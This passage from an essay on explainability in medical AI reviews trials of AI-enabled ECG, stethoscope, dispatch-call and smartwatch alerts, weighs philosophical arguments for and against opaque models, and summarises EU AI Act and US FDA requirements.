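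*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports that clinicians ordered an echocardiogram for 49.6% of patients with a positive result, compared with 38.1% in the control group, where the model ran but nobody saw its results. The alert therefore changed the decision for about one flagged patient in nine. Among flagged patients, 19.5% received a new diagnosis in the AI group and 14.5% in the control group. With roughly 700 flagged patients in the AI group, that is about 35 extra diagnoses from about 80 extra scans, a good result for an alert that gave no explanation.

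After the trial, Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, spoke to 29 of the clinicians. They chose the five teams that had followed the alerts most often and the five that had followed them least. Their reasons for not acting were mostly practical:

- The patient already had known heart disease, or was dying of something else.
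- The alert came by email, outside the patient's record and between appointments. One clinician described the result as an extra half-hour phone call in the day.
- Another department had ordered the ECG, and nobody knew who should follow it up.
- A scan costs several thousand dollars, and the patient might not need it.

Opacity came up as a problem for talking to patients. One clinician was uneasy about phoning somebody out of the blue to suggest heart failure "because a computer said so". The clinicians suggested seven kinds of improvement to the tool, and none was to explain individual predictions. They also rarely opened the report in the patient's record after getting the email, so they would seldom have seen a heatmap placed there. The study doesn't rule out that opacity made clinicians less willing to act on the alerts, since they may have blamed email for a reluctance that had several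 causes. Still, the teams that ignored the alerts raised much the same themes as the teams that followed them.

Use of the tool varied a great deal between clinicians. Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*, classed 41 clinicians as high adopters and 124 as low adopters. High adopters diagnosed low ejection fraction in 33.9% of their flagged patients, and low adopters in 16.9%. Some difference is expected, because the team defined adoption as ordering the scan, and clinicians who order more scans find more disease. The more useful result is that high adopters were more often nurse practitioners and physician assistants, more often worked in family medicine and tended to have less complex patients. Everyone got the same report without explanations, so the lack of explanations can't account for the differences in adoption unless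 it bothers some of these groups more than others.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in a Taiwanese hospital where doctors outside cardiology got an on-screen alert when the model rated a patient as high risk. They ordered an echocardiogram for 231 of 629 flagged patients (37%) with the alert and 248 of 583 (43%) without it. Yet the scans showed low ejection fraction in 34.2% of cases with the alert and 20.2% without it.

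Tsai and colleagues suggest that the alert made doctors more selective. It is hard to see how, because every flagged patient had the same label, which gave doctors no way to choose which of them to scan. More of the flagged patients saw a cardiologist (29.3% against 23.5%), which explains part of the higher yield, but the yield was also higher among those who didn't. The team also changed the main outcome and follow-up period it had first registered, and updated the registry more than a year after recruitment ended. The result needs to be replicated before others build on it.

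A third kind of alert flagged hospital patients at high risk of dying. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes a trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, in which the physicians received a report and warning messages. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group died within 90 days. That is about one fewer death for every 143 patients.

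This trial is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that clinicians need explanations. A warning that a patient may die doesn't identify an illness, and no scan can confirm it. The physicians presumably examined the patients more closely and found something to treat. An alarm can apparently help by directing physicians' attention to a patient, even if no one understands why it went off.

### The stethoscope that doctors stopped using

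The clearest failure of adoption also involved a model that gave no explanations. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomised 205 UK general practices to use an AI stethoscope or continue usual care. The device records 15 seconds of heart sound and ECG, and its three algorithms each give a yes-or-no result for low ejection fraction, atrial fibrillation or valve disease. Heart failure detection did not differ between the groups (rate ratio 0.94, 95% interval 0.86 to 1.02).

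Over a year, 972 clinicians examined 12,725 patients with the AI stethoscope, or about one a month each. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that by the end, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it rarely. According to Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, the researchers blame extra steps in the consultation and poor links to the record system. The published summaries don't list the model's opacity as a barrier.

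Accuracy may have mattered more than the researchers acknowledge. Two-thirds of the people whom the stethoscope flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it. A GP who sends three patients for tests and gets one confirmed diagnosis may reasonably decide that the device isn't worth the trouble. The researchers also report that patients examined with the device were about twice as likely to get a heart failure diagnosis, but this may be partly because GPs chose whom to examine and would naturally choose people with breathlessness and swollen legs.

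### Alarms that people ignored, and alarms on the wrist

The best argument that a lack of explanations limits a model's usefulness comes from a randomised trial in Copenhagen, which Hildt (2025) describes in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* An AI system analysed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. The model recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who didn't. They seem to have disregarded the alerts, which came without reasons.

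Hildt thinks the lack of an explanation could have played an essential role, but she notes that nobody has studied the dispatchers' reasons. Poor training and frequent false alerts are equally plausible causes. Unlike clinicians in the heart clinics, a dispatcher has seconds to decide and no second test to order, so she must believe the alert or disregard it. A good explanation could help if it were very short, such as the caller's phrase that triggered the alert.

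Consumer watches send unexplained alerts to people with no medical training. They use pulse sensors to detect the irregular rhythm of atrial fibrillation, and US regulators have cleared several for this purpose. In the Apple Heart Study, which enrolled more than 400,000 people, 0.52% received a notification. Osonuga, Dave and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Devices and Machine Learning in Cardiovascular Monitoring*, distinguish two figures that people often confuse. An ECG patch worn later confirmed atrial fibrillation in 34% of the notified people who returned usable data. When the watch and the patch recorded at the same time, 84% of notifications were correct. The first figure is lower largely because atrial fibrillation comes and goes.

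The study doesn't show how doctors in ordinary practice respond to such notifications. Some watches can also record a single-lead ECG, which a cardiologist can use to check the patient's heart without knowing how the pulse algorithm works. For a freezing detector, the closest equivalent would be a short video saved with each alarm, though few patients would want a camera running at home.

The trials provide little evidence that opacity has stopped adoption in cardiology. In *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*, Chen, Huang and Hou (2026) list the field's obstacles as poor labels, poor calibration, weak performance at new sites, badly chosen alarm thresholds and too little evidence that patients benefit. Clinicians still tell interviewers that they want explanations, but the obstacles they described in the EAGLE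 and stethoscope trials were mostly about time, responsibility and false alarms.

### Is tested accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that AI, like other medical treatments, should be judged by careful testing rather than by a plausible story about why it works. Medicine has always used treatments before understanding them. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades because trials showed that it worked, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong. Choosing a less accurate model because people can follow its reasoning would harm some patients.

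Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the technical side in 2021. They argued that current explanation methods can't give reliable reassurance about an individual decision, and that thorough validation on new patients protects people better. They had in mind cases like the biased pneumonia model, whose heatmaps didn't reveal the bias to hospital doctors.

The best reply to the comparison with drugs is that a drug tested in one hospital usually works in the next, while a model may not. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of 34 publications that found no consensus on whether clinical AI needs to be explainable, quotes a critic who makes this point. A detector of diabetic eye disease that had beaten specialists in development rejected many images from a Thai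 hospital because the lighting was poor. Another critic argues that accuracy doesn't by itself improve patients' health, and the stethoscope and emergency-call trials support this.

Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare a patient with the people in the training data without any explanation of the output, and that a model can give a sensible-looking explanation and still fail in a new hospital. They are right, but London's position justifies opaque models only after serious testing, which is more demanding than its supporters sometimes admit. The low ejection fraction model has been through a trial with 22,641 patients. FM-FoG's team had recordings from only 23, so by London's standard nobody should rely on it yet, even with a heatmap.

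### Models that people can read from the start

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use models whose actual calculations a person can follow, rather than opaque models with explanations added afterwards. She argued that such an explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation matches the model in nine cases out of ten, the user can't tell which cases it gets wrong. She also denied that models people can follow are generally less accurate.

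Emory's rule-based tremor software and the prototype-based EEG network that Rudin helped design both support her argument, since each outperformed the black-box model it was compared with.

However, a readable model needs features that people can name, and low ejection fraction may not have enough of them on an ECG. Readable rules can also be bad. Hospitals have long used rule-based software to interpret ECGs, and *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 39% of automatic interpretations were wrong. Doctors still use such software and reread the trace themselves.

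Rudin's position seems strongest for tremor. Freezing is an intermediate case, because a rule could detect trembling legs but would have very little movement to measure in a motionless freeze. Anyone building a freezing detector should at least publish the score of a simple frequency-based rule on the same patients, to show what the transformer adds.

### What doctors owe patients

A third argument for explanations is that, however accurate a model is, a patient has to consent to treatment and somebody has to answer for mistakes. The philosopher Luciano Floridi would add explicability to the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Hildt argues that with a black box, a person can only choose whether to rely on it.

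Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors already make diagnoses without knowing the cause. Doctors call an illness "idiopathic" when nobody can identify its cause, and they reach other diagnoses by ruling out the alternatives. Patients consent to treatment in both cases because they can understand the likely benefits and harms. On accountability, Blackman and Veerapen compare an AI tool to a clinical guideline, which a careful doctor weighs against everything else she knows about the patient. They complain that many critics treat using AI as if it meant relying on AI alone.

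The comparison with guidelines is only partly convincing. A doctor who disagrees with a guideline can look up the studies behind it and dispute them, but she can't do that with an unexplained score, so she needs other evidence. If the score suggests a weak heart, she can order a scan to settle the question. If a device counts 40 freezes in a month, there may be no other evidence, and a patient whose medication changes because of that count can fairly complain if nobody can show what the device detected. A record of the events would answer that complaint, but an attribution map over the ankle signal doesn't provide one.

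Blackman and Veerapen do accept the argument against black boxes that act alone. FM-FoG acts alone when it triggers a vibration. The stakes are low if a false alarm only vibrates the ankle, but they would be higher if a later version adjusted a drug pump or a brain stimulator.

### What the rules require

Under the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device. This would normally include a freezing detector that informs treatment. Three of the Act's articles are relevant to explanation.

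Article 13 requires that a high-risk system be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limits, but they must cover its ability to provide information that explains the output only "where applicable". Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to interpret the output correctly, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop the system. Neither article requires an attribution map, and a manufacturer could try to comply with clear performance figures and good training.

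Article 86 gives people a limited right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that they believe have harmed their health, safety or rights. The explanation must describe the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not how the network computed its score. The right applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, so it doesn't cover a medical device that is high-risk simply because it is a medical device. Annex III does list software that classifies emergency calls, so the right would probably cover the Copenhagen system.

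The 2024 text of the EU AI Act applies the high-risk rules to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, along with Article 86, and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. On either timetable, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind medical device makers in late 2026.

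US law treats explanation differently. Since 2016, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has exempted decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This gives developers a strong incentive to explain those recommendations, but not if the software analyses a medical image or a signal or pattern from a signal acquisition system, because another condition excludes such software. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, works within these conditions. ECG models fail the signal condition however well their predictions are explained, and ankle-sensor models almost certainly do too. FM-FoG would also fail to qualify because it addresses the patient, and the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

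A sensor model therefore has to go through the FDA's ordinary review, which requires evidence that it is safe and effective. For example, the agency's rule for pulse-analysis software on consumer watches requires the maker to test the algorithm clinically, describe the situations in which it may perform poorly, and show that users can interpret the output correctly and know when to seek care. Draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices also recommends telling users about a model's data, performance and limits. A maker could do all of this with a model that doesn't explain individual alarms.
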